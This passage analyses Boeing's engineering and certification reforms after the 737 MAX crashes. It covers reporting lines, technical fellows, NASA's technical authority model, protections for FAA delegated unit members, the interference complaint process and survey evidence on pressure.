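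About 1,500 of Boeing's most senior specialists, its technical fellows, maintain the practices, and an engineer who wants to depart from a practice needs their approval. This is the reform's clearest transfer of authority from program leaders to technical specialists. For example, if a practice required two independent sensors for any system that can move the horizontal stabilizer, a program leader who wanted to save money by using one sensor could not grant the exception and would have to obtain it from the fellows on technical grounds.

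How much the fellows' review matters depends on how often they refuse exceptions. Boeing publishes the number of practices, but not how many exceptions engineers request or fellows refuse. A fellow may also work on the aircraft in question and want it to succeed. Practices contain only what people have already learned, so they offer little help with a new kind of system.

Technical design reviews, which began in 2021, are meant to catch some of what the practices miss. Engineers present a design to independent experts early, when mistakes cost less to fix. The experts look for errors and check that the design meets its requirements. Boeing also uses the reviews when it audits how it builds safety-critical items. A team compares the engineering drawings with the manufacturing plans, build records and service history, then watches the installation on the factory floor. If the team finds a hazard,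 it may call a design review to help decide whether to change the drawing, the installation plan or the design. Boeing describes the reviews as frank discussions and has not said that the reviewers can stop a design.

A functional chief engineer leads a discipline across the whole company, while a chief project engineer leads the engineering of one aircraft. In 2024, as part of the effort that began with the functional chief for safety and airworthiness, Boeing opened the SAFE Lab, a center where engineers who are unsure of their approach to a hazard assessment can consult specialists. Boeing also gives these engineers online courses and kits containing the relevant processes, tools and design practices.

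Human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, illustrates why a company might want such posts. Boeing's specialists in the field had an integral role in the 757 and 767 flight decks, and the FAA's expert panel called their work the gold standard of its time. Reorganization, decentralization, downsizing and the relocation of the headquarters then eroded their influence. A company-wide function has more reason than an aircraft program to maintain a discipline after the aircraft is finished. Even so, Boeing was still rebuilding this expertise when the panel reported in 2024, more than four years after the realignment. It hired a chief engineer for human factors that year. The panel also heard complaints that Boeing's chief pilot had less authority than the chief engineer.

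### A design dispute under the old and new lines

Suppose an engineer on a new airliner finds that a cockpit warning depends on a single sensor and wants to add a cross-check against a second one. The change requires new software and more testing, and it would delay the first deliveries by three months. The program leader thinks the existing design is good enough. (The case is invented, but it resembles the synthetic airspeed indicator that MAX managers turned down in 2013.)

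Before September 2019, the engineer would take the proposal to a supervisor, who would take it to the chief project engineer, who worked for the program leader. Suppose the program leader weighed a certain delay against a failure that might never happen, and refused. He would not have to win the technical argument, because he controlled the money, the schedule and the careers of the other three. The engineer could write to Boeing's chief engineer through a dotted-line reporting relationship. The chief engineer could ask awkward questions, but the engineer would still depend on the program leader for the next raise.

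Under the new reporting lines, the engineer's supervisor reports to another engineer, and so on up to the chief engineer of Commercial Airplanes and then to McKenzie. Persisting with an objection should no longer threaten the engineer's pay, although the two poor appraisals suggest that it sometimes can. Whether the engineer gets the second sensor then depends on the grounds for the objection.

If the single sensor breaks an airworthiness rule, the program leader should not be able to keep it, because a unit member or the FAA has to reject the design. That was also true before 2019. If the sensor departs from a design practice, the program leader has to persuade a technical fellow to approve an exception, which is a new requirement.

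The hard case is a design that satisfies both the regulations and the design practices but that the engineer considers unsafe. The program leader can prevail in several ways. He can decline to fund the study that would show how often the sensor fails. He can propose adding the cross-check after the first deliveries, when the change will be more expensive and the engineer may be working on something else. Or he can persuade the engineer's manager, who deals with the program every day and may want to avoid conflict.

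If the manager backs the engineer, the dispute goes up both reporting chains, to McKenzie and the president of Commercial Airplanes. The first person with authority over both is the chief executive, or a chief operating officer if Boeing has one. Few disagreements about a single warning will get that far. The program leader is still worse off than under the old structure, because he has to convince at least one person who does not work for him. But he still controls the schedule, and very likely the budget, so he can often get his way by waiting.

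### NASA's technical authority

NASA faced a similar problem after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but the mission's managers did not obtain them. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

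Boeing asked Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator at the time of the accident, for advice, according to Arnold (2019) in *Boeing Report To Include Overhaul Of Safety Procedures*. O'Keefe liked that Boeing was looking for systemic fixes, as NASA had.

In the system NASA eventually adopted, technical authority passes from the administrator through the agency's chief engineer and its field centers to an engineer on each project. There are separate lines of authority for safety and for health and medical matters. The project manager still runs the project and makes most decisions, but the people who hold technical authority do not depend on the project for funding, and the manager cannot waive requirements under their authority.

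NASA also has a procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it anyway or file a formal dissent. If they file one, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present the document together to the next level of management. If that does not settle the matter, it goes up another level, as far as the administrator. The project manager may proceed in the meantime, but the managers above on both lines have to know.

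So in the sensor example, a NASA project manager could also go ahead with the single sensor for a while, but he could not cut the objectors' funding or ignore the objection until it lapsed. Boeing has safety reviews and Speak Up, but it has not published a comparable procedure for design disagreements or said that anyone in the engineering function has funding outside the programs' control.

NASA's administrator can still overrule the engineers. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its safety chief both declined to endorse the next shuttle launch because of the risk from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July. The disagreement was at least in the open, and the head of the agency accepted the risk rather than the manager with a launch date to meet.

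Boeing would find some of NASA's approach hard to copy. Congress funds NASA, which can set money aside for engineers before any project spends it, while a manufacturer pays for its engineers from aircraft revenue. But NASA gives independent funding only to the people who hold technical authority, and Boeing could do the same for a few hundred senior engineers without changing how it pays for the other 57,000.

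### Arguments for and against the realignment

Boeing argued that a single engineering organization would strengthen technical expertise and make design decisions more transparent. Arnold said that in such an organization, an engineer who spots a problem can "send up a flare" that senior officials will see. Boeing also extended its technical career track up to vice president, so specialists can reach that rank without moving into program management, which gives them less reason to please program leaders.

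The obvious drawback is that the change could slow the development of aircraft, as Washington Examiner's *Boeing panel expected to issue safety recommendations* warned in 2019. A program leader now has to meet a delivery date with engineers who report to somebody else, and if the aircraft is late, each side can blame the other. Boeing evidently still wanted engineers to care about the date, since it said the realignment would promote focus on "customer, business unit and operational priorities." The 777X and the 737-10 are both years late, but the pandemic, technical faults and a stricter FAA would have delayed them under any structure, so their delays provide little evidence about the realignment's effect.

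Another worry is that engineers who belong to a central function will lose touch with the factory. Hyslop said in 2022 that Boeing had put design engineers on the factory floor and that this was making a big difference. But Plunkett and Anderson (2024), two officials of the union SPEEA, wrote in *Status report* that over the previous ten years Boeing had relocated or eliminated more than 60 percent of the union's manufacturing planner jobs. Planners create and maintain the plans mechanics follow to build an aircraft. About half of that decade came before the realignment, so the new reporting line cannot be the whole explanation.

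At Boeing, where engineers work probably matters more than whom they report to. On January 30, 2026, Boeing told employees that it would move the remaining 787 engineering work to South Carolina, according to *Union Says Boeing Violated Contract; Seeks ‘No Layoff’ Guarantee for 787 Engineers*, a statement from IFPTE, SPEEA's parent union. SPEEA objected that managers had told it only the day before to expect no such decision. The move brings engineers closer to the 787 assembly plant but takes the work away from the Seattle area, where most of SPEEA's members are. The FAA's expert panel had already found that some engineering unit members outside Washington state felt isolated, with little organized mentoring.

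SPEEA did not oppose the realignment in the 2024 memo. Its complaints are mainly about retaliation and Boeing's control over the channels for reporting problems, which the realignment did not change. The union proposed a reporting program that it would run jointly with Boeing and the FAA. Boeing's counterproposal would have restricted the roles of the union and the FAA, according to Plunkett and Anderson, and the company also declined to sign a letter protecting engineers who speak up. Relations had been better in 2020, when SPEEA's executive director, Ray Goforth, told Fortune that management had come to the contract talks to collaborate.

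The union has its own interest here, since a joint program would give it more influence. The memo presents a long list of relocations as attempts to contain unions, then blames those relocations for the panel's finding that Boeing relied on dispersed engineering expertise without coordinating it. The panel made that observation about the ODA and did not attribute it to labor policy. The union's position on retaliation is better supported, because people the panel interviewed expressed similar fears.

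The lack of a separate budget seems a more serious weakness than slower development or distance from the factory, because an engineer with an independent boss may still be unable to pay for a test. Reporting lines can also change without changing how people work. When Boeing later gave engineering unit members new supervisors, some members told the FAA's expert panel that they had little or no contact with those supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

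### The March 2026 reorganization

On March 12, 2026, Boeing named Lane Ballard chief technology officer and created a group called Engineering & Technology Innovation, which combines the company's technology teams with the office of the functional chief engineers (Boeing, 2026). Boeing said this would let engineers work more closely with innovators and deepen their skills. Ballard had been chief engineer for supply chain and systems engineering, and before that ran the 787 program and Boeing's South Carolina operations.

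In 2019 the directors wanted someone else to handle technology so that the chief engineer could focus on engineering. The new group puts the people who set Boeing's engineering standards alongside those who develop its new technology, apparently under one executive. That could help the standards keep up with new materials and software, but it could also leave the functional chiefs competing with more exciting projects for Ballard's attention and put them one step further from McKenzie. Boeing did not say whether the functional chief for safety and airworthiness was part of the move.

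The reorganization seems to have happened entirely within McKenzie's organization. Boeing has not announced returning any engineers to the business units, and Nimmergut's role in the SPEEA talks suggests that the central function still manages them in 2026. An unannounced transfer of a few teams would be hard to detect from outside. The safety engineers apparently moved with Ruhmann, but they did not return to the programs either.

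## New supervisors and protections for staff who act for the FAA

The 2019 realignment put engineering unit members under the chief engineer, along with the rest of the engineering function, but did not settle who should supervise them directly. Members could presumably still report to the manager of a design team whose documents they approved. Boeing took another four years to change that.

### From the 2019 merger to the 2023 move

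The merger of Boeing's two ODAs in 2019 put airliner and defense approvals under one set of ODA administrators, who run the unit and deal with the FAA for it. In 2021 Boeing separated the administrators from the design engineers and the business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. According to Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024), the company finished giving unit members "an independent reporting structure" within the engineering function in 2023, and added dozens of senior managers to support it. The members' new supervisors are engineering leaders with backgrounds in certification and safety.

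Boeing dates the separation to 2021 but calls 2024 the first full year of the new structure, because the administrators moved in 2021 and the members followed over the next two years. This timing may also explain part of what the FAA's expert panel heard about members who still worked for their old supervisors. The panel did its interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, when the move was under way or had just finished.

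The move may have left unit members who inspect finished aircraft in the business unit. Boeing described the move as aligning members with engineering organizations, and the FAA's expert panel discussed it only for engineering unit members. The panel also described unit members as working in both Commercial Airplanes and the central engineering organization.

An engineering unit member now answers to two parts of the company. The supervisor, who controls the member's pay and career, reports up through the engineering function to the chief engineer. The administrators, who oversee the delegated work, belong to the Regulatory Administration and Airworthiness group in the office of the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer. Since Ruhmann's appointment in 2025, these two reporting lines appear to meet only at the chief executive. Neither a supervisor nor an administrator who wants an approval controls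 both the member's pay and the ODA.

However, the engineers who prepare documents for Boeing as the applicant also belong to the engineering function. An employee who acts for the FAA and rejects a colleague's report therefore works for the same chief engineer, McKenzie, as that colleague. McKenzie has no delivery target like a program leader's, but he is responsible for the quality of the report.

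In 2023, Boeing also gave unit members a digital badge that appears in email and on its internal websites, so a manager who writes to one can see that the recipient may be acting for the FAA. This change is smaller than the others but may matter more from day to day.

### What Congress added in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020. It made interference with unit members' work an offense for individual managers, gave the FAA a say in who joins the unit, and guaranteed members access to the agency.

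The ban applies to any "supervisory employee" of a company that makes airliners and holds an ODA, even if that person is not the member's own supervisor, so it covers the leader of an aircraft program. Engineers with no supervisory role are exempt, though the company can still be liable for what they do.

The law defines interference in two ways, according to the text on FindLaw. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior," such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to improperly influence the member. The second is the presence of ordinary duties that conflict with the delegated work, regardless of intent. The second definition seems to fit the case of the whistleblower Kucera, who had to prepare engines for the same tests he ran for the FAA.

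The law defines interference narrowly. A manager can punish a staff member who acts for the FAA with a mediocre appraisal and a polite explanation, neither of which is blatant. The FAA's older regulation is broader and covers any "other interference" with delegated work. Boeing could therefore violate the regulation even if no individual manager had broken the law.

A manager who violates the ban faces a civil penalty for each violation. The section on interference sets no amount and refers to the general schedule of aviation penalties. The FAA can also fine the company, as it proposed to do in South Carolina, and can suspend or terminate its ODA. Termination would be the heaviest penalty, but the FAA would then have to do the work of more than 1,000 people, so Boeing has reason to doubt that the agency would impose it.

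Congress also changed how people join the unit. A company that designs aircraft can still choose its candidates, but since January 1, 2022, the U.S. Code has barred them from becoming members "unless approved by the Administrator" of the FAA. The agency has 30 days to decide and may not delegate the decision to the company. It considers technical skill, knowledge of the rules, any recent enforcement record and "good moral character." It can let a candidate start work during those 30 days, but if it then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision the candidate made. Congress also told the FAA to check the qualifications of people who were already members at companies that build airliners.

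The FAA can withdraw its approval of a member at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate, and no court can review that decision. Boeing needs the FAA's consent to add someone to the unit, but the section does not require that consent for a removal. If Boeing removes a member for refusing approvals, the FAA has to treat the removal as interference and prove that it was.

Under the U.S. Code, neither the FAA nor the company may prohibit a member from "communicating with, or seeking the advice of" FAA staff. This overrides the kind of company procedure that the Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized after the crashes. Under this provision, the members who had doubts about MCAS would have been free to call the FAA, but not required to.

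The law made such a call more natural by requiring the FAA to assign its own specialists to advise members who make findings at manufacturers of large airliners and their engines. The advisers must stay in regular contact with their members and monitor their work. This restores some of the contact that engineers had with the agency before ODA.

The 2020 law also deleted an instruction that the FAA "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual unless it found a safety reason to withhold one. Congress had included that instruction in a law of October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first MAX crash.

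### FAA notices and the 2025 order

The FAA put the new rules into practice through a series of temporary notices. It issued the first, *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Improvements Regarding Interference with Unit Member (UMs)*, in August 2021, and a replacement each September from 2022 to 2024. The 2022 version gave companies 90 days to submit new procedures or risk suspension of their authorization.

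The most important addition came in September 2023, when the FAA's *N 8100.18* created an Interference Review Team inside the agency. Until then, the Organization Management Team, the FAA group that oversees a company's ODA, decided alone whether to accept the company's conclusion that no interference had occurred. That group deals with the company regularly, so a second opinion from elsewhere in the FAA is an improvement.

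The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) also loosened a rule on investigations. Once a year, companies must ask all their unit members anonymously whether they know of unreported interference. Earlier notices required a full investigation of any "yes" answer. The FAA called this requirement an error and removed it, so companies must now evaluate the answers but need not investigate each one. The change is practical because an anonymous answer may not contain enough information to investigate, but a member who is too frightened to give a name may now get no investigation.

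The 2024 notice was due to expire on September 7, 2025. On October 1, the FAA issued its permanent successor, the order *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), which remains in force. The FAA (2024) had said that the draft order covered interference, contact with the agency, approval of new members and the assignment of advisers. The agency had planned to add the policy from its notices to the order but to keep the Interference Review Team under separate arrangements.

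Ethics training is the main change of 2026. Congress had required it in 2024, and a new FAA notice makes it annual, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams*. New members and administrators have 60 days to complete it, and anyone who misses the yearly course cannot continue delegated work. The course must cover the company's own procedures, so a member who changes employers must take it again. The requirement does not cover supervisors outside the ODA, who are most likely to apply pressure.

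### The route of an interference complaint

The law requires a unit member who experiences interference to report it promptly to the office the company has designated. The member may also report it to the FAA's Organization Management Team or its hotline. Colleagues who witness interference can report it too. The deadlines below come from the 2024 notice.

1. The company tells the Organization Management Team about the complaint within two business days, with a summary and whatever evidence it has.
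2. An ODA administrator at the company takes charge of the investigation and has 30 days to finish it, unless the FAA grants more time.
3. The company sends the FAA its report within another 15 days. The administrator states whether interference occurred and explains why. If it did, the company also has to find the cause and correct it.
4. The Organization Management Team has 30 days to propose accepting or rejecting the report.
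5. The Interference Review Team has 30 days to agree or disagree, and the company gets the answer within 15 days after that.

A complaint can therefore take 120 days even if everyone meets their deadlines. If the FAA rejects the report, it explains why and either tells the company what to do next or asks for a meeting.

The investigation is the weak point in these protections. Even when a member reports interference directly to the FAA's Organization Management Team, the team usually asks the company to investigate. The FAA then judges the company's evidence and reasoning. An investigator who never asks for a program manager's messages can still produce a file that supports a finding of no interference. The FAA can investigate for itself, and Boeing's senior managers must acknowledge in writing that the agency may investigate changes to a member's pay or duties, but the routine procedure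 does not require the agency to interview the member.

It makes sense to start a complaint with the company because it has the records, can separate the two people involved the next morning, and has to fix its own management whatever the FAA decides. The administrators who investigate at Boeing are outside the programs and engineering, so they do not work for the managers most likely to be accused. They are less suitable when the complaint is about the safety office.

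While the complaint is open, the notice does not stop the company from reassigning the member, giving or withholding a raise, or sending the disputed document to another reviewer. Any of these might count as reprisal, but the member would have to add it to the complaint and wait again.

### What the ombudsperson can do

The FAA's expert panel described the ombudsperson as "a neutral third party" who advises and assists unit members with any work-related concern. Members can therefore discuss a problem that may not amount to interference, such as a supervisor who has become unfriendly, and ask about their options. Boeing calls the program a confidential and independent channel.

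Boeing has not said that the ombudsperson can change an appraisal, restore an assignment or decide whether interference took place. The administrator who investigates decides for the company whether there was interference, subject to the FAA's review. The company must pass every report of alleged interference to the FAA within two business days, so the ombudsperson probably has to stay out of the formal process to keep the promise of confidentiality. A member who wants an official finding still has to file a complaint.

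The program came out of a lawsuit. After the crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf in the Delaware Court of Chancery, alleging that the board had failed to oversee aircraft safety. The directors settled in November 2021, and the terms included an ombudsperson for employees who do delegated work. Boeing lists the program among its own safety improvements, which is a fair description, but it started the program in 2022 to carry out the settlement.

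The lawsuit also helps explain why the ombudsperson reports to the board committee twice a year. Shareholders had complained that directors did not hear about safety problems, and these reports give directors an account from someone who has talked to the unit members. The account is filtered because the ombudsperson also reports to the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer and has to protect people's identities. For example, directors can learn that members at one site fear their managers, but they may not learn which managers.

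### A refused test report

Suppose a unit member is reviewing a report on a brake test for a new airliner. The test team used brakes from an early batch, and the drawings have changed since. She refuses to approve the report because it does not show that the current brakes comply. Repeating the test would delay the program by five weeks.

The program leader may argue to her that the change to the drawings was trivial, and if he is right, she should reconsider. He cannot lawfully threaten her, and he cannot approve the report himself. He may also bypass her, since Boeing, as the applicant, can take a dispute to the FAA. FAA employees told the expert panel that the agency's managers had in some cases reached agreements with Boeing that overruled a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either.

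Suppose the refusal stands and the program loses its five weeks. The last column of this table is partly inference because Boeing has not published all its rules on personnel decisions.

| What is at stake | Who decides | How the program leader may still have influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Her supervisor in the engineering function | By telling the supervisor that she is hard to work with |
| Appraisal | The same supervisor | By asking for a lower rating, or by leaving her out when he praises the team |
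| Ordinary assignments | Engineering managers, who have to staff the programs | By asking for someone else on the next project |
| Delegated assignments | The ODA administrators, though the FAA can withdraw her approval | By asking for a different reviewer |
| Place in a layoff ranking | Engineering management | Indirectly, if her ratings count |

Under the reforms, the program manager no longer decides any of these things and can only try to persuade someone else. The supervisor of the engineer who rejected the report has a background in certification and may well tell him that she was right. But the supervisor also has to work with the program next year, and the engineers who wrote the report may be colleagues from the same function. The supervisor could therefore give in, as one manager reportedly did by lowering two engineers' ratings at the request of the 777 and 787 managers.

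The supervisor may also help assess her delegated work. The FAA requires Boeing to audit its ODA every year, and the audit includes an evaluation of how well each engineering unit member represents the FAA. The expert panel found that people outside the ODA took part in these evaluations, including the company supervisor who controls the member's pay and career. It recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing them from the process.

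If her next appraisal is worse than the last, she has to show that it is connected to the brake test. The FAA's notice counts reprisal as interference and mentions changes to pay, duties, work location and employment status. But it describes reprisal as punishment for reporting interference, and she has only refused to approve a document, so she would have to argue that the appraisal was meant to influence her future decisions. Her supervisor can say that she was slow or communicated poorly, and may believe it.

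Her position is stronger if she acts early. She can call her FAA adviser on the day she refuses, so that the agency knows her reasons before anyone at Boeing can describe her as difficult. She can also ask the ombudsperson for advice. If she files a complaint about the appraisal on March 2, she may not have the FAA's answer until June 30, and Boeing would not have to wait for it before laying her off in April.

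### Designees chosen by the FAA

The main alternative is to return to individual designees, whom the FAA would appoint and supervise directly. Boeing would still employ and pay them but would no longer run the unit through which they work.

The best argument for this is that it changes whose opinion matters to the designee. The engineer in the brake example would get her authority from the FAA, and an FAA supervisor who had watched her for years would evaluate her work. Boeing could not remove her from delegated work by dropping her from a list. A complaint would also go first to the FAA instead of back to Boeing for investigation.

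Senator Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested that Congress had already achieved much of this, but she overstated the FAA's control. She said the 2020 law strengthened the FAA's oversight and "put them in charge of these employees" (Cantwell, 2024, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*). The law lets the FAA accept or reject Boeing's candidates, advise them and dismiss them from delegated work, but Boeing still picks the candidates, supervises them and decides on their raises.

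The FAA prefers the present system of delegating to organizations because it is easier to manage. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), by the aviation trade association NATA, quotes the 2025 order as calling the management of organizations "more efficient for the FAA" than managing many individual designees. The agency intends to reduce the number of individual designees over time.

The numbers support the FAA on this point. If one FAA supervisor could properly oversee 20 of Boeing's 1,000 or more unit members, the agency would need at least 50 supervisors for Boeing alone, more than the entire staff of its Boeing office in the MAX years. Supervisors with more designees would know each one less well, and knowing them well is the main purpose of supervising them.

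The companies' expertise, another common argument for the present system, is a reason for the FAA not to do everything itself. It doesn't settle who should choose and supervise the delegates. Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who served on the expert panel and lost his sister in one of the MAX crashes, told the same hearing that delegation of some sort is "here with us forever." He said the FAA cannot match the companies' experts but needs staff who can understand what those experts are doing. He explicitly included individual designees among the possible forms of delegation.

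A better argument for ODA is that it makes the company responsible. Because Boeing holds the authorization, it has to train its managers, investigate pressure on staff, correct the causes and report to the FAA, and it can lose the authorization if it fails. With individual designees, the FAA would have to impose these duties some other way or deal with each manager's misconduct case by case.

Appointment by the FAA would also leave individual designees at Boeing dependent on the company for their pay. Boeing would still supervise them, appraise their work and include them in its layoff rankings. The FAA's managers might overrule them too, as they overruled the agency's own specialists on the MAX's rudder cable.

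The FAA could probably get most of the benefit without abolishing the ODA. It could require its consent before Boeing removes a member from the unit, just as it already approves new ones. It could exclude company supervisors from the yearly audit, as the expert panel suggested. It could also examine the appraisals and layoff rankings of members who have recently refused an approval, which would be much less work than supervising 1,000 people. Some members might then refuse approvals to protect themselves from a layoff, as Boeing might object, but the FAA's advisers know the rules and could tell a sound refusal from an opportunistic one.

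## Evidence on whether delegated staff became more independent

Most public evidence about pressure on Boeing's unit members since the MAX crashes comes from interviews and surveys of the members themselves. The FAA interviewed a few dozen in 2021, its expert panel talked to more in 2023, and Boeing has surveyed the whole unit every year since 2022. Their answers have become more favorable, but it is hard to tell how much the pressure has actually eased, and even harder to tell how much the new reporting lines contributed.

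### The FAA's interviews in 2021

From May to July 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 people who then did delegated work for Boeing. Eleven of them raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Bloomberg. One said that pressure "happens all the time from design engineering." None of the comments that the FAA passed on to Boeing alleged a broken safety rule.

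With a sample of only 32 people, even if the FAA chose them at random, the true share across the unit could have been anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. If it chose people it already had reason to worry about, the figure would be too high. CBS News reported that the FAA planned to survey everyone in the unit, but the next such survey to become public was Boeing's own.

The interviews show that the problem still existed almost two years after the 2019 realignment. The complaint about design engineers suggests that it persisted partly because moving them and the engineering unit members out from under program managers did little to reduce arguments between the two groups. Boeing had not yet finished giving unit members new supervisors, so the interviews are more useful as a baseline for judging that later change than as evidence of its effect.

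### How the expert panel worked

Congress ordered a fuller review in the 2020 law, and the FAA's expert panel carried it out from March 2023 to February 2024. The panel's 24 members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Each interview lasted at least an hour, and the Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

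The panel included people from NASA, the FAA, pilots' unions and other manufacturers with ODAs. Several members worked for companies that sell engines to Boeing or buy its aircraft. The machinists' union and SPEEA were also represented, SPEEA by Richard Plunkett, who later co-wrote its memo on retaliation. Because the members had such different interests, the lack of any dissent gives the findings some weight.

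The method had limits. Boeing supplied the documents and arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If the briefings had any effect, they probably made people more guarded, so the interviews would understate problems. Nondisclosure agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published findings, so outsiders cannot check the documents.

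The panel also rarely gave numbers. It reported that "some" engineering unit members still answered to their old supervisors, but did not say how many. Panel member Javier de Luis acknowledged at an April 2024 hearing that the panel had no power to conduct a statistically significant review and that he was recounting anecdotes (hearing transcript, Senate Commerce Committee, *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2025).

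### What unit members told the panel

The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation and had sent employees a clear message about unit members' independence. Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California who served on the panel, said at the same hearing that moving members from the program side of the company to the functional side could fix the problem.

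The panel was less hopeful about pay and furlough ranking, which managers could still use to punish a member. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it. De Luis said the panel had heard several reports from people who believed they had been denied a raise or transferred for speaking up.

Any one of these accounts might have an innocent explanation, and retaliation is hard to prove, even for the FAA. In the South Carolina case, the agency had alleged that Boeing retaliated against an ODA unit manager for reporting undue pressure. It dropped that allegation after investigating further and reduced the penalty by $33,333, according to the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022).

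The new supervisors gave engineering unit members less protection in practice than on the organization chart, because some members had little or no contact with them. A supervisor who has hardly seen a member's work has to ask someone about its quality before deciding on her raise. The obvious person to ask is her old manager, whose influence the reorganization was supposed to remove. The panel was also concerned about company supervisors' role in the yearly audit, and it recommended that Boeing find a way to evaluate whether the new structure was working.

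ODA members outside Renton and Everett, Boeing's main airliner plants near Seattle, felt that the ODA's managers gave them less support. Reporting to a more sympathetic supervisor helps less when that supervisor is in another state and the program manager works in the same building.

The emphasis on interference also made some unit members and other engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and people sometimes took a heated technical argument for interference. Engineers who avoid unit members until the paperwork is finished miss advice that could have improved the design. The panel wanted Boeing to make clear that unit members may mentor the engineers who prepare a submission.

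The FAA caused some of the trouble. Its managers had at times agreed with Boeing to overrule unit members. A member who refuses an approval and then sees the FAA grant it may decide that refusing again is not worth the effort, regardless of who sets her pay. The panel also heard that FAA staff had asked members for information beyond their delegated work, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers, which put the members in the awkward position of reporting on their employer.

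Meshkati told the senators that the other manufacturers represented on the panel "do ODA correctly," so the arrangement itself was not to blame. He may be right, but the panel reviewed only Boeing's ODA, and much of what it knew about the others would have come from members who worked for them.

### Boeing's yearly surveys

Boeing's surveys provide numbers that the panel could not. In May 2022, Integrity Lab, an outside firm founded by Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, surveyed about 1,000 unit members for Boeing. The firm worked with the FAA on the questions. The response rate was 71 percent, about twice the usual rate for such surveys, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. Boeing has surveyed the unit every year since.

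Boeing publishes only percentages, so the last column of this table is an estimate from the response rates.

| Year | Boeing employees surveyed | Response rate | Perceived interference | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 1,000 | 60% | 40.1% or 44% | 240 to 265 |
| 2022 | About 1,000 | 71% | 13.9% | 99 |
| 2023 | More than 900 | 66% | 12.1% | 72 |
| 2024 | More than 900 | 67% | 8.9% | 54 |
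| 2025 | More than 900 | 62% | Not published | Unknown |

The largest fall, between 2019 and 2022, is also the least reliable, because Boeing conducted the 2019 survey itself and asked different questions. The 2019 result is also uncertain, since Aviation Week gives 40.1 percent and Gates, in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, gives 44 percent.

The period the questions covered may also matter. Boeing's recent surveys ask about interference in the last 12 months. If the 2019 survey asked whether a member had ever felt pressure, someone a manager pressured in 2016 would count in 2019 but not in 2022. Soltes told Gates that the members who saw interference as a problem in 2022 mostly cited examples from the past, so a question with no time limit would have produced a higher figure.

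The surveys from 2022 on are similar enough to compare, but the yearly changes are small. The figure fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points by the usual formula, so the fall could easily be chance. It fell by 3.2 points the next year, just within the margin of about 3.5 points. Over both years it fell by 5 points, with a margin of 3.4, which is unlikely to be chance.

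The usual formula for the margin of error assumes a small sample from a large population, but about two-thirds of the unit answered these surveys. Correcting for this reduces the margins to about 2 points. The fall between 2023 and 2024 then passes the test, but the fall between 2022 and 2023 still does not. Either way, the decline since 2022 looks real among the people who answered.

For 2025, Boeing reports a "statistically significant improvement" in perceptions of interference since 2022 but gives no percentage. With about 560 answers, any figure up to roughly 10 percent would be a significant improvement on the 13.9 percent in 2022. The figure could have risen since 2024 and Boeing's statement would still be true. Boeing had published the percentage in each of the three previous years, so the omission raises the suspicion that 2025 was no better than 2024, though the company may simply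 have shortened its summary.

### Missing answers and departing members

About 300 of the Boeing employees surveyed in 2024 did not respond. If nonrespondents in 2022 had experienced interference as often as respondents, about 24 percent of the 2024 nonrespondents would have to have experienced it for the whole unit to have been no better off that year. That is nearly three times the rate among 2024 respondents. The gap is large, but frightened employees have the most reason not to answer. The 2022 questionnaire appears to have let Boeing sort the results by location and job function, so a unit member at a small site might well have worried about being recognized.

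Boeing pays for the survey and decides which results to publish. The involvement of the outside firm and the FAA makes a slanted questionnaire unlikely, so selective publication is the greater concern. In 2022, 24.1 percent of respondents expressed some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, down from 37.1 percent in 2019. Boeing's published summaries for 2023 and 2024 don't include a comparable figure, even though the expert panel had singled out retaliation as a remaining weakness.

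Soltes said that around 20 percent of employees in most large multinationals fear retaliation. Mike Dostert, a recently retired FAA safety engineer, told Gates that a quarter was "a terrible result" and that no one should fear retaliation. Dostert has the better argument, because delegated staff, unlike most employees of a multinational, are supposed to act for the regulator.

The unit's membership also changed. Many experienced engineers left during the pandemic, and in 2021 the FAA complained that Boeing was replacing them with younger people who lacked the necessary expertise. De Luis told the Senate Commerce Committee that another large group had left in the year before because a pension problem made staying expensive. Boeing has since added members to make up for retirements.

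This turnover could lower the survey figure without any change in how managers behave. When members who remembered the worst years of the MAX program left, their grievances dropped out of the survey. Their replacements may be less sure of their judgment and refuse fewer approvals, which would give managers less reason to pressure them. Turnover could also raise the figure, because inexperienced members may be easier to pressure and Boeing's training has taught everyone to recognize interference.

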